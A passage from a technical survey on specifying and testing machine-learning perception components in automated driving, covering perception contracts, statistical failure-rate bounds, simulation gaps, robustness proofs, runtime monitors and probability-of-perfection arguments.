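The rarer the assumption, the less we can learn about the component from the left-hand side. The same is true in testing, where only about 100 of 10,000 random demands would involve snow. If a tester found no broken contract in the 10,000 demands, we could say with 95% confidence that the contract fails on at most 0.03% of demands. For demands with snow, the same evidence would only support an upper bound of about 3%. Testers should therefore report how many runs met the assumptions, and not count the others as successes.

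Vin and colleagues define the probability that a component satisfies its contract as the probability of the implication from assumptions to guarantee, whereas Burton's acceptance criterion, described earlier, uses the probability of the guarantee given the assumptions.

Both have their uses. A component maker should state the conditional probability, because it does not know how often its customers will drive in clear air. The conditional figure is also the right one for comparing two sensors, and for any condition that is rare but dangerous. The probability of the implication suits an engineer who is assembling a whole system under one fixed profile, since it limits how often a component breaks its contract there. It always needs P(A) beside it, because

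P(G) ≥ P(A implies G) + P(A) − 1

For the laser in clear air, the implication holds with a probability of at least 0.99991 and the assumption with a probability of 0.9, so the guarantee holds on at least 0.99991 + 0.9 − 1 = 89.991% of all demands. For the snow mode, the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.99 + 0.01 − 1 = 0, so these probabilities do not show that the guarantee ever holds.

### Perception contracts

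A correct output is hard to define for a camera system that finds lanes or pedestrians. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) avoids having to define one. Whatever happens inside it, a perception system eventually delivers estimates of quantities such as the car's position in its lane. A perception contract specifies which errors in those estimates the rest of the system can tolerate.

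The method starts with a controller that is safe when it has perfect information. Engineers prove this with an invariant, a condition that stays true from one step to the next, such as "the car is in its lane and steering to stay there". The contract is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true state and an estimate. A pair belongs in the contract only if the controller, acting on the estimate, preserves the invariant in the true state.

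The permitted error therefore varies with the situation. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than a car at the edge or at an angle. A single limit such as "within 20 centimetres" would be needlessly strict in the first case or too loose in the second.

Astorga and colleagues generate the contracts automatically from a finite set of images with known true states. A learning program proposes a formula, written as a decision tree, that accepts all the estimates the neural network produced for those images. A verification program then looks for a pair of true state and estimate that the formula accepts but that violates the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program proposes a new formula.

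They tested the method on a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows rows of crops, both using neural networks for vision. They report that the contracts generalised well to images from test runs and identified safe perception with high precision.

Engineers can prove that the system is safe if perception satisfies its contract. They cannot prove that perception satisfies it, because no formula defines which images correspond to which true states, so they need tests. Checking estimates against the contract catches errors that watching for accidents can miss, such as a bad estimate that a car survives on a dry road but that would have sent it off a wet one.

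*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) summarises the idea as two conditions. The contract must allow everything the real perception system does over at least part of the environment, and the whole system must stay safe when the contract replaces the perception system. The first condition is easier to meet with a loose contract and the second with a strict one, so a poor perception system may have no contract that meets both.

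A controller in operation has only an estimate of the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore defines an inverse contract, which takes an estimate and returns a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. A controller that used the contract landed a quadcopter safely by camera despite perception errors, while a baseline controller without it failed.

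### Partial specifications

Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian completely can still write down some of what they know. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) discusses a sufficient condition based on legs, a torso, arms and a head. Anything that meets this condition counts as a pedestrian, but the condition is partial because it does not cover, for example, someone half hidden behind a parked van.

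Salay and Czarnecki also describe what they call the grounding problem. The rule defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg" and "head", and nobody can specify those in terms of pixels either. They suggest using other kinds of specification language that have a formally defined meaning and that software can draw inferences from. One example is a model that represents an object as a flexible arrangement of parts, which researchers had already used to detect pedestrians. Their paper assesses the software requirements of ISO 26262, and it supports partial specifications with argument rather than an experiment on a detector.

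Other partial specifications avoid the grounding problem because they do not depend on what a pedestrian is. Rueß and Burton describe resilience, the requirement that a small change to an input should leave the output the same or similar. For an image x and a small distance ε, the network must give the same answer for every image less than ε from x. They also expect a sequence of outputs to obey the laws of physics. A detector that reports a pedestrian moving ten metres in a twentieth of a second has made an error, whatever the object was.

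Such properties can expose faults, but a detector that never reports anyone satisfies both. A partial specification therefore cannot replace a requirement to detect the people who are present.

### Requirements based on human perception

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. For example, frost on the lens should not affect the machine's decision unless it is heavy enough that people also start to make mistakes.

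To find that point, they first needed to measure how much an image has visibly changed. Their score is 0 for changes that people cannot see or that improve the image, and otherwise 1 minus an established measure of how much visual information the image retains. They then used a HAZOP checklist for computer vision, which links each change to a possible hazard, to choose which changes to study. Of 50 image transformations in two software libraries, 45 were relevant to safety, and they selected eight, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast.

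Hu and colleagues derived two kinds of requirement from experiments in which about 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in the altered images. For frost, a model's accuracy must not fall when the change scores 0.84 or less, and the proportion of images that keep their original label must not fall when the change scores 0.91 or less. An automatic procedure creates test images within these limits and checks whether a model meets the requirements.

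They applied the procedure to 13 image classification models and found reliability gaps that other methods had missed. In their first example, the widely used model ResNet50 fails to recognise the car in three of the eight altered images, although people can easily recognise it.

The accuracy requirement compares a model's accuracy on degraded images with its own accuracy on clear ones. A model that recognises 60% of cars in clear images passes if it also recognises 60% in frosty ones, so a safety engineer has to add a minimum accuracy. The method also assesses single images and leaves out changes over time, whereas braking may fail only after several missed detections in a row. Finally, the requirement is low in conditions where people see badly, such as on an unlit road, even though the harm budget may require better performance there.

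In Astorga's study, a perception contract comes from what the controller needs, so it changes if the controller does. Hu's study instead bases the requirement on human perception. Such a requirement can apply to any vision system, but meeting it does not show that a particular car will stop in time.

### Can "detects pedestrians" be specified?

Several works question whether anyone can formally specify what a pedestrian detector must do. The survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) considers formal design specifications generally infeasible for learned models, because developers convey the task through training data. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls an unambiguous definition of "pedestrian" an open issue. The dictionary definition it quotes, "a person going on foot", would exclude someone in a wheelchair, so the paper suggests that the specification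 may have to use "person" to reflect the real intention.

The specification does not need to contain the full definition. Seshia and colleagues would specify the whole system instead, and they consider a "likely specification" inferred from the learned component's behaviour enough for testing that component. Astorga and colleagues put this into practice by specifying only the errors that affect the controller. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) similarly focus on a known weakness of pedestrian detectors, which is that they locate pedestrians imprecisely in the image. They redefined how this imprecision is measured to reflect the safety goal, which led them to add a cautious processing step after the detector. When they translated their argument for that step into formal proof obligations and attempted the proof, they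 found that the argument was missing some claims.

This reply works well when the next component needs only a position. The requirement for the emergency brake could be "report any object in the car's path that is more than 30 centimetres tall", without mentioning pedestrians. But this also covers cardboard boxes, and every stop for a box counts against the budget for unnecessary braking. If the budget is too small to allow these stops, the controller needs to distinguish people from boxes, and the specification must again define what counts as a person.

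Testing also requires some specification. To count how often a detector misses people, someone has to decide which test images contain people, and those decisions amount to a specification by example. Labelling images is easier than writing a definition, because a person who sees an image of a wheelchair user can tell without a rule that the car must stop. Some cases are still borderline, such as a reflection in a shop window, and the labelling instructions should settle these before testing starts.

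A practical specification may have to combine several kinds of requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. Its learned component must perform satisfactorily at normal recognition and reject inputs that do not resemble its training data, to avoid unnecessary braking. The second requirement makes the component check an assumption about its input. Before either requirement can be tested, the specification needs figures that define satisfactory performance and a measure of similarity to the training data.

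### Assumptions too strong, guarantees too weak

A guarantee is easier to prove under demanding assumptions, but the proof then covers fewer of the situations that occur in use. In the braking study by Vin and colleagues, the sensor makers' guarantees covered 35% of the simulated situations. In a second study, on a drone, the figure was 53%. Evidence for the remaining situations had to come from testing.

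The problem is more severe for proofs about neural networks. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, grouped similar inputs with the same correct output and tried to prove that a network gives that output throughout the region around each group. They applied the method to a collision-avoidance system for drones, starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known answers. They proved 177 regions safe, 52 of them only against particular wrong answers. One of the contracts guarantees the answer "clear of conflict" if the five scaled inputs differ from a given point by no more than 0.28 in total. There is no guarantee outside the proven regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose guards that detect such inputs and take a safe action.

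If a contract's assumptions contradict each other, no run can satisfy them all, so every component meets the contract with probability 1. A simple safeguard is to require at least one recorded run in which all the assumptions held.

Seshia and colleagues would ideally use the weakest assumptions that still support the guarantee, but they accept that engineers may have to choose stronger ones that a system can monitor and a person can understand. For example, the assumption "no rain" excludes some drizzle in which the laser would work well, but a car can check it with an ordinary rain sensor.

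A specification can also offer several guarantees. Sljivo distinguishes contracts that apply in every system from those that apply only in some. The laser's maker could require a stable power supply in every system, then guarantee readings within 1 metre in clear air and within 3 metres in light rain. Engineers can also calculate the conditions under which a guarantee holds. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses perception contracts to find the environmental conditions, such as lighting, in which a vision-based control system remains stable. One of its examples is an automated landing system for aircraft.

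A guarantee can also be too weak. A sensor that always reports 80 metres satisfies the guarantee "The reading lies between 0 and 150 metres". "The car eventually stops" sets no deadline, so no finite test can refute it. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead require the car's speed to reach zero within three seconds of a red light. Whether a guarantee is strong enough depends on what the next component needs. If the controller tolerates only overestimates below 5 metres, a guarantee that they stay below 10 metres is useless to it, however high the probability that the guarantee holds.

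### Mismatched meanings at interfaces

Two components can each meet a sound specification and still fail together because their designers attach different meanings to the same value. Suppose the laser is 2 metres behind the front bumper and measures the gap from its own position, while the controller brakes when the gap from the bumper falls below 35 metres. When the gap from the bumper is 34 metres, the laser correctly reports 36 and the car does not brake. Type checking would not detect the mismatch, because both values are decimal numbers in metres.

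Zheng and colleagues want an interface to define units, coordinate systems, the period for which a value is valid, the vocabulary of objects and the source of the information. A failure can occur if two components interpret any of these differently. For example, a time stamp may record when the sensor took a reading or when it sent it. A perception team may class someone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, while the control team expects that person to be classed as a pedestrian.

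Missing values are especially easy to misread. If the laser has no reading, reporting 0 makes the car brake unnecessarily, while reporting 150 may let it drive into an obstacle it has not measured. Zheng and colleagues recommend an explicit output for "unknown" or "degraded". The specification for the next component must then state how that component responds to this output.

The specification should also define what a component's uncertainty scores mean. For example, a detector may give a pedestrian a score of 0.9 even though only 70% of its detections with that score are correct. If the control team reads 0.9 as a probability, it will expect 10% of those detections to be false alarms, when the actual rate is 30%.

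## Measuring how often a component breaks its specification

Once a specification defines failure, testers can measure how often a component fails. They draw demands at random from the operational profile, run the component on each one and check whether it kept its guarantee. They then use the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability per demand, with a stated confidence.

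### Random testing and the Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose the emergency brake's perception system handles n test demands without a failure. Its failure probability p could still be above zero. If the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.) Showing that p is at most 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 demands without a failure, and 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million. If a car meets one emergency in 100 hours of driving, as in the illustrative harm budget, encountering 300,000 real emergencies takes 30 million hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would need seven and a half years to drive that long.

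Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that also works when some tests fail. For k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. Vin and colleagues use the one-sided form of this method for all their simulation tests.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
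| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,700,000 |

One failure in 300,000 tests raises the bound from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the original bound with a single failure takes only 58% more tests, although Bloomfield and Rushby call the number needed in the presence of failures "astronomical". Repairing the fault usually adds more testing than this, because the repaired component is a new one and its count starts again from zero.

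A component also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the target, it has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 demands without a failure. At 10⁻⁶, the chance is 74%.

Formulas simpler than Clopper-Pearson are unsafe when failures are rare. The usual textbook approximation estimates the spread of the results from the observed failure rate, so after ten tests without a failure, its upper bound on the failure probability is zero. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies learned by trial and error, rejects such approximations for this reason and uses Clopper-Pearson because its stated confidence holds for every number of tests and every true failure probability.

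Testers must fix the number of tests in advance, because deciding when to stop by looking at the results invalidates bounds of this type (Chen and Weng, 2026, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*). Suppose a team plans 300,000 tests, sees one failure and continues to 474,000 in the hope of seeing no more. A component with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁵ would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time, so the team's confidence is about 92%, not 95%.

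### When the bound holds

The calculation does not check whether the tests represent real driving, so the bound holds only for the mix of demands tested. Suppose perception fails on one snowy demand in 1,000 and never otherwise. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁵ if 1% of the test demands involve snow, but 10⁻⁴ in a region where 10% of demands do. A test mix that only approximates real driving can still be useful if engineers can limit the mismatch. If no situation is more than three times as common on the road as in the tests, the failure probability on the road is at most three times the bound.

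The tests also need a correct judge of failure. A judge that detects only half of all failures doubles the true bound, to 6/n when it has recorded no failures. The judge must check what the guarantee requires. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never established her path. A judge that checked only whether the system detected an object would have recorded a success.

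Camera images are often not independent tests. At 20 images a second, a car collects 300,000 images in a little over four hours, and a tester who counted each image as a separate test could claim a bound of 10⁻⁵. If those images show 1,000 different pedestrians, and the system detects each pedestrian either in every image of them or in none, there are only 1,000 independent tests and the bound is 0.3%. Some statistical methods do not assume independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) both start from an assessor's partial beliefs about the software and report the most pessimistic conclusion that those beliefs and the test results allow.

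Finally, the component in service must be the one the testers examined, and in the same state. If testers restart the software before each demand, they will miss a fault that builds up over ten hours of driving, such as a memory leak.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulators make it practical to run large numbers of tests. If one simulated demand takes ten seconds to compute, 200 computers can run 300,000 of them in about four hours. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated car, as Vin and colleagues note about their own results. Running more simulations tightens the bound without making the simulator more realistic.

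*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the gap between simulation and reality can mislead testers. A simulator that is less demanding than reality gives false confidence because it fails to expose real failures. One that is more demanding, or unrealistic in some other way, produces false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults the car does not have. The gap can arise in the road and weather, the behaviour of other road users, the sensor signals, the estimate of the car's position, the vehicle dynamics or the computer that runs the software.

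Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies that measure or reduce this gap. Although 94% of them report some kind of measurement or validation, only 61 report more than one family of metrics, such as the realism of the sensor data and the behaviour of the car. Even these 61 do not establish that a particular discrepancy changes a test result. For example, how realistic simulated rain looks to a person may not predict how much its inaccuracies affect the car's braking.

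One response is to add an allowance for the gap between simulation and reality. Chen and Weng describe a method by Vincent and colleagues that assumes a limit on how much worse reality can be than the simulator, and is valid only if that limit is right. Another method, SureSim, estimates the correction from matched pairs of real and simulated trials, which can be hard to arrange. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap, with a stated probability, for every state and control input of a system.

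Chen and Weng's own method stays valid however bad the simulator is. It treats every possible value μ of the true failure probability as a claim to bet against. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 for each claim. Before each real trial, the bettor chooses a stake λ using the simulators' predictions, and the result y (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ)

If μ is the true value, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every μ for which the wealth reaches 20. A poor simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but only real trials count as evidence. Testers may stop at any time. In experiments on artificial data and real robots, its intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of the methods Chen and Weng compared it with, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials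 or fewer.

When failures are very rare, the method needs many real trials, and no simulator can remove that limit. The stake cannot be so large that the wealth might become negative, so a success can multiply the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ). After n successes the wealth is at most (1 − μ)⁻ⁿ, which reaches 20 when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 0.05. This matches the Clopper-Pearson bound, so showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ with bets on real trials alone still takes about 300,000 of them. Claiming such a figure from fewer real trials requires an assumption about the simulator or prior confidence in the design.

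### A separate failure rate for each situation

A single failure rate can hide conditions in which a component usually fails. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides a component's operating conditions into situations and keeps a separate guarantee for each. If engineers describe the conditions by rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night), there are eight situations. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation.

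The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real car without controlling it. For each situation, CUBICS counts r successes and s failures and converts them into an "opinion", a term from subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that represents ignorance separately:

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The expected probability of success is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. With no data, the uncertainty is 1, so the expected probability is 0.5. To get an overall figure, CUBICS weights each situation's opinion by how likely the situation is.

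Sometimes the car cannot identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of situation A and a 20% chance of situation B, CUBICS adds 0.8 to A's failure count and 0.2 to B's for each failure. This can blur the differences that the method is meant to reveal. For example, if A is clear weather with a 1% failure rate and B is fog with a 50% rate, a failure has a 93% chance of having happened in fog, yet CUBICS assigns 80% of it to clear weather. If every observation were this ambiguous, both situations would have an estimated failure rate of 10.8%.

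Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS on simulated data with eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. The estimates started out almost completely uncertain and had converged towards the true rates after 5,000 cycles, with wider ranges for rare situations than for common ones. The program was always given the true situation, so this test did not test the sharing of evidence.

They then applied the method to YOLOv12, a neural network that finds objects in images. They had trained it on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They sorted its 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day and counted each annotated person as one trial.

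| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled rate of 65% is close to the rate on clear days but far from the rate in foggy twilight. The high uncertainty for fog also shows that 22 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. With the same counts, the Clopper-Pearson method shows only that recall in foggy twilight is above about 9%, with 95% confidence. If several of the 22 people were in the same image, the trials were not independent and even this bound is too precise.

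When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, the expected recall was identical to the pooled figure, 0.6532. The uncertainty was about 21 times larger but still below 0.002. The useful information is in the separate rows, and a plain table of counts by weather would also have revealed the problem in fog. Herd and colleagues present their contribution as a way to put such counts into contracts and update them as a car collects evidence, not as a new statistical theory.

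The estimates for rare situations depend heavily on correct labels. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly reduce the method's benefit without making it overconfident. But with their counts for fog, if just 1% of the clear-day results were mislabeled as foggy, the expected recall in fog would double to 0.51 and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03.

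The study covers only single components. Herd and colleagues suggest that a perception system's guarantee could support a planning system's assumptions, but leave this to future work. They also count a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car, so the 35% miss rate is not a failure probability per demand. The method never discounts old evidence, even if performance drifts, and it cannot account for situations that nobody has listed.

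The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten properties with three values each produce 59,049 situations. Three million tests spread evenly would give each situation about 51 tests, enough to show a failure probability below 6% if none of those tests failed.

### Attackers and robustness proofs

All these estimates concern demands that arise by chance. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, some inputs still cause failures, and an attacker who finds one can present it on every demand. During an attack the failure probability may be close to 1, even though the statistical bound for ordinary driving is correct.

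Such inputs exist for many neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe image changes that are invisible to people but alter a network's answer, and small stickers that make a network misread a traffic sign. An attacker may also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that the network responds wrongly to a particular pattern. If that pattern appears in one in a billion ordinary demands, 3 million random tests will almost certainly miss it.

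A robustness proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every input in a stated region, such as all images in which no pixel differs from an image x by more than ε. The guarantee holds no matter who chooses the input from that region. Rueß and Burton call this property resilience.

One way to do this is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a tiny network might take inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 and report an obstacle when 2a − b is positive. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The score lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the network always reports the obstacle. For a larger network, a program repeats this calculation layer by layer. The ranges tend to become too wide because the program doesn't track how values rise and fall together, so it may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

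*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the available techniques. Exact methods turn the question into constraints for a solver, but work only for small networks. Approximate methods, such as the one above, handled networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons. For networks with millions of neurons, researchers often sample random changes to the image and estimate how many alter the network's answer. This brings back the original difficulty, because an attacker does not choose changes at random.

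Verification tools continue to develop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The contest uses a standard format for specifications, so different tools can check the same specification.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that guaranteed robustness had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and that robustness is not the same as accuracy. For example, a detector that never reports a person is perfectly robust but inaccurate. The guarantee also covers only the chosen region of inputs. A region that allows only small changes to each pixel excludes a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

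Robustness proofs also do little to reduce the random testing that camera systems need, since a new photograph will hardly ever fall within a small distance of a stored one. They are more useful for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input collision-avoidance network of Păsăreanu and colleagues, where proven regions can cover a measurable share of the demands. The operational profile cannot supply a probability for an attacker's deliberate choice, so the specification needs a separate assumption about attacks, for instance that nobody can change a pixel by more than ε, and a proof that holds under that assumption.

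### Monitoring the assumptions after deployment

A test result depends on assumptions that may stop being true once the product is in use, so engineers add monitors to check them. In the laser's illustrative specification, the air is clear on 90% of demands, and the laser gives a wrong reading on 1% of the rest. Suppose a rain sensor detects 99% of the demands where the air is not clear. The laser then operates outside its assumptions without warning on one demand in 1,000, and gives a wrong reading without warning on one in 100,000. Because these rates depend on how often the monitor fails, it needs its own specification and measured failure rate.

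Monitors can also reveal that the operational profile has changed. If the fleet's records show clear air on only 80% of demands, the laser's overall error rate rises from 0.0011 to 0.0021, although the sensor performs as well as before in each kind of weather.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the lesser claims in an assurance case. For example, a car might have to stay at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong. Near misses are far more common than collisions, so engineers can learn about a problem before anyone is hurt.

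### A two-step proposal for statistical guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing verification and testing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need, because failures of a neural network are too easy to find. They propose to analyse and test the whole system first, including the interactions between its parts, and then to examine the learned components in detail. At both levels they want guarantees of the form

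P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the upper bound on the error probability and 1 − δ is the confidence in that bound. For example, 300,000 tests without a failure give ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.05. Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a network as an average over the operational profile, so it is the same quantity as the failure probability per demand in IEC 61508.

A guarantee for a component can limit its average chance of failure over all possible next inputs or its chance of failure on the current one. The average is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. If snow affects both the camera and the brakes, the analysis needs a guarantee for the current input, because the average does not show that the two failures tend to coincide.

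To obtain such guarantees, Bensalem and colleagues propose running the network with a monitor. They record the network's internal representations of known examples, group similar ones and draw a box around each group. Some boxes contain examples that the network got right, and others contain mistakes. During operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new input's representation falls into a box of correct examples, and rejects the answer if the representation falls into a box of mistakes. The monitor's coverage matters as well as its accuracy, because a monitor that rejected every answer would be safe but useless.

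The proposal outlines a bound on the error within each box and another on how often future inputs will fall outside all the boxes. It leaves combining them to future work, so it does not yet provide the overall guarantee it aims for.

Showing that failures are rare still takes many examples in each box. A box with 1,000 independent examples and no errors supports a bound of 0.3%, far above 10⁻⁵. With 100 boxes and 95% confidence in each bound, about five of the bounds could be wrong. Engineers can be 95% confident in all 100 bounds if they require 99.95% confidence in each, which raises the bound for a box with n examples and no errors from 3/n to 7.6/n. The same correction applies when each situation has its own guarantee.

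### Evidence after retraining or a move

Developers often retrain learned components, and manufacturers sell the same car in new places. Written specifications help determine how much evidence they can keep after these changes. The table applies to the emergency brake.

| Evidence | After retraining perception | After moving to a new region |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the controller keeps its contract | Still valid | Still valid |
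| Robustness proofs for the perception network | Repeat | Still valid for the same input regions |
| Perception failure rate over all demands | Measure again | Measure again, or reweight by situation |
| Perception failure rate in one situation | Measure again | Valid if the situation is really the same |
| Test results for the controller | Check the new estimates it receives | Check the new demands it meets |
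| How often the air is clear | Still valid | Measure again |

Vin and colleagues emphasise that when engineers analyse a system by component, they have to retest or reverify only the components that changed. If the perception system is retrained, engineers can safely reuse the controller's proof, because it covers every distance estimate that meets the contract's assumptions. Reusing results is less safe if they have only tested the controller. Those tests used estimates from the old perception system, and the retrained one may make different errors, so the controller's operational profile can change even though the controller is the same.

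Old test images are also of limited use for a retrained network. If developers added the images it had failed on to the training data, success on them shows only that the network has learned those images. Establishing a new bound of 10⁻⁵ requires another 300,000 demands not used in training, so a team that retrains every month would need 3.6 million a year.

Engineers can keep more of their test results when a system moves to a new region. If "rainy, night" means much the same in both places, they can reweight the failure rates for separate situations, as they would the laser's results for each distance. But the same label may cover different conditions. The study by Herd and colleagues would count rain at night on a lit German motorway and on an unlit mountain road as one situation, and engineers would need new tests to find out whether the camera performs equally well on both.

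## Turning a proof into a failure probability

The illustrative harm budget allows the emergency brake's controller to fail on at most one demand in a million. A proof that the controller satisfies its contract should help show that it meets this limit, but the proof doesn't provide a failure rate. Engineers can obtain one by estimating how often the proof's assumptions fail, or by treating the proof as evidence that the controller may contain no faults. They can also use a proven component to guard a less reliable one and calculate a failure probability for the pair.

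### Estimating how often the assumptions fail

If a proof is sound and covers the harm in question, the harm can occur only when an assumption is false. Its probability is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that the individual assumptions are false:

P(harm) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + …

The sum is often higher than necessary, since a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm.

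Rushby takes this approach to aircraft computers, whose hardware develops random faults at about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target for catastrophic failures. In the pair of identical controllers described earlier, a distributor sends every sensor reading to both. Rushby compares the pair's output with that of an imaginary controller that never fails, and the model checker finds four ways for a wrong output to get past the checker:

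- Both controllers are faulty and produce the same wrong output.
- The distributor sends a wrong reading to one controller, and a fault in the other makes its output match.
- The distributor sends the controllers different readings, and both compute the same wrong output from them.
- The distributor sends the same wrong reading to both controllers.

The proof assumes that none of these happens, so we need to estimate how often each one does. Suppose the distributor and each controller fail independently, once in a million hours. The first case requires both controllers to fail in the same hour, which has a probability of 10⁻¹², and to agree on a wrong output. The second also needs two faults. Designers can eliminate the third by sending the readings to the checker as well, so that it detects when they differ. The fourth needs only one fault. If, for illustration, one distributor fault in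 100 has this effect, it happens at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. Rushby considers it unlikely as a random fault but warns that a design mistake could cause it.

The small figures for double faults depend on the controllers failing independently, which designers try to achieve with separate power supplies and locations. Rushby sets aside strong radio fields, which could upset both controllers at once. If one controller fault in 1,000 had a shared cause that produced the same wrong output in both, the first case would occur at 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the entire rate the target allows. He also assumes, for simplicity, that the checker never fails. A real checker is also hardware, so the sum needs a term for its failures.

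The method works well when the assumptions rarely fail. It gives little information about the example laser sensor, whose assumption of clear air is false on 10% of demands. The sum also omits the possibility that the proof contains a mistake or concerns the wrong property. A given proof is either right or wrong, so engineers can't measure how often this happens on the road and must instead judge how confident they should be in the proof.

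### Possible perfection

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes a puzzle about the aviation guidelines DO-178B. The guidelines set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 if it would be "hazardous" and 66 if it would be "catastrophic". The corresponding failure rates are about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. The step from "hazardous" to "catastrophic" adds only a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, and it is hard to see how this could make failures a hundred times rarer.

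Littlewood's solution was to treat the objectives as support for the claim that the software is perfect, rather than for a particular failure rate. Perfect means that the software will never fail, however long people use it. Nobody can be certain of this, but an assessor can assign a probability to it, and meeting more objectives should raise that probability.

A perfect program must have the right requirements, whereas a correct program can meet a mistaken specification and still cause an accident. However, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) counts only critical failures, so a perfect brake controller could record the wrong date in its log. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao) defines perfection for a specific operating environment, so a controller might be perfect in Arizona but not in Norway.

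Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure probability, so

P(failure on a demand) = P(faulty) × P(failure on a demand, given faulty)

If there is a 5% chance that the controller contains a fault, and a faulty controller would fail on one demand in 10,000, the probability of failure on a given demand is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. If nothing is known about how a faulty controller would behave, it might fail on every demand, so the probability of failure could be as high as 5%.

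The benefit of possible perfection is greatest over long periods. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and q its failure probability per demand if it has some. Then

P(no failure in n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

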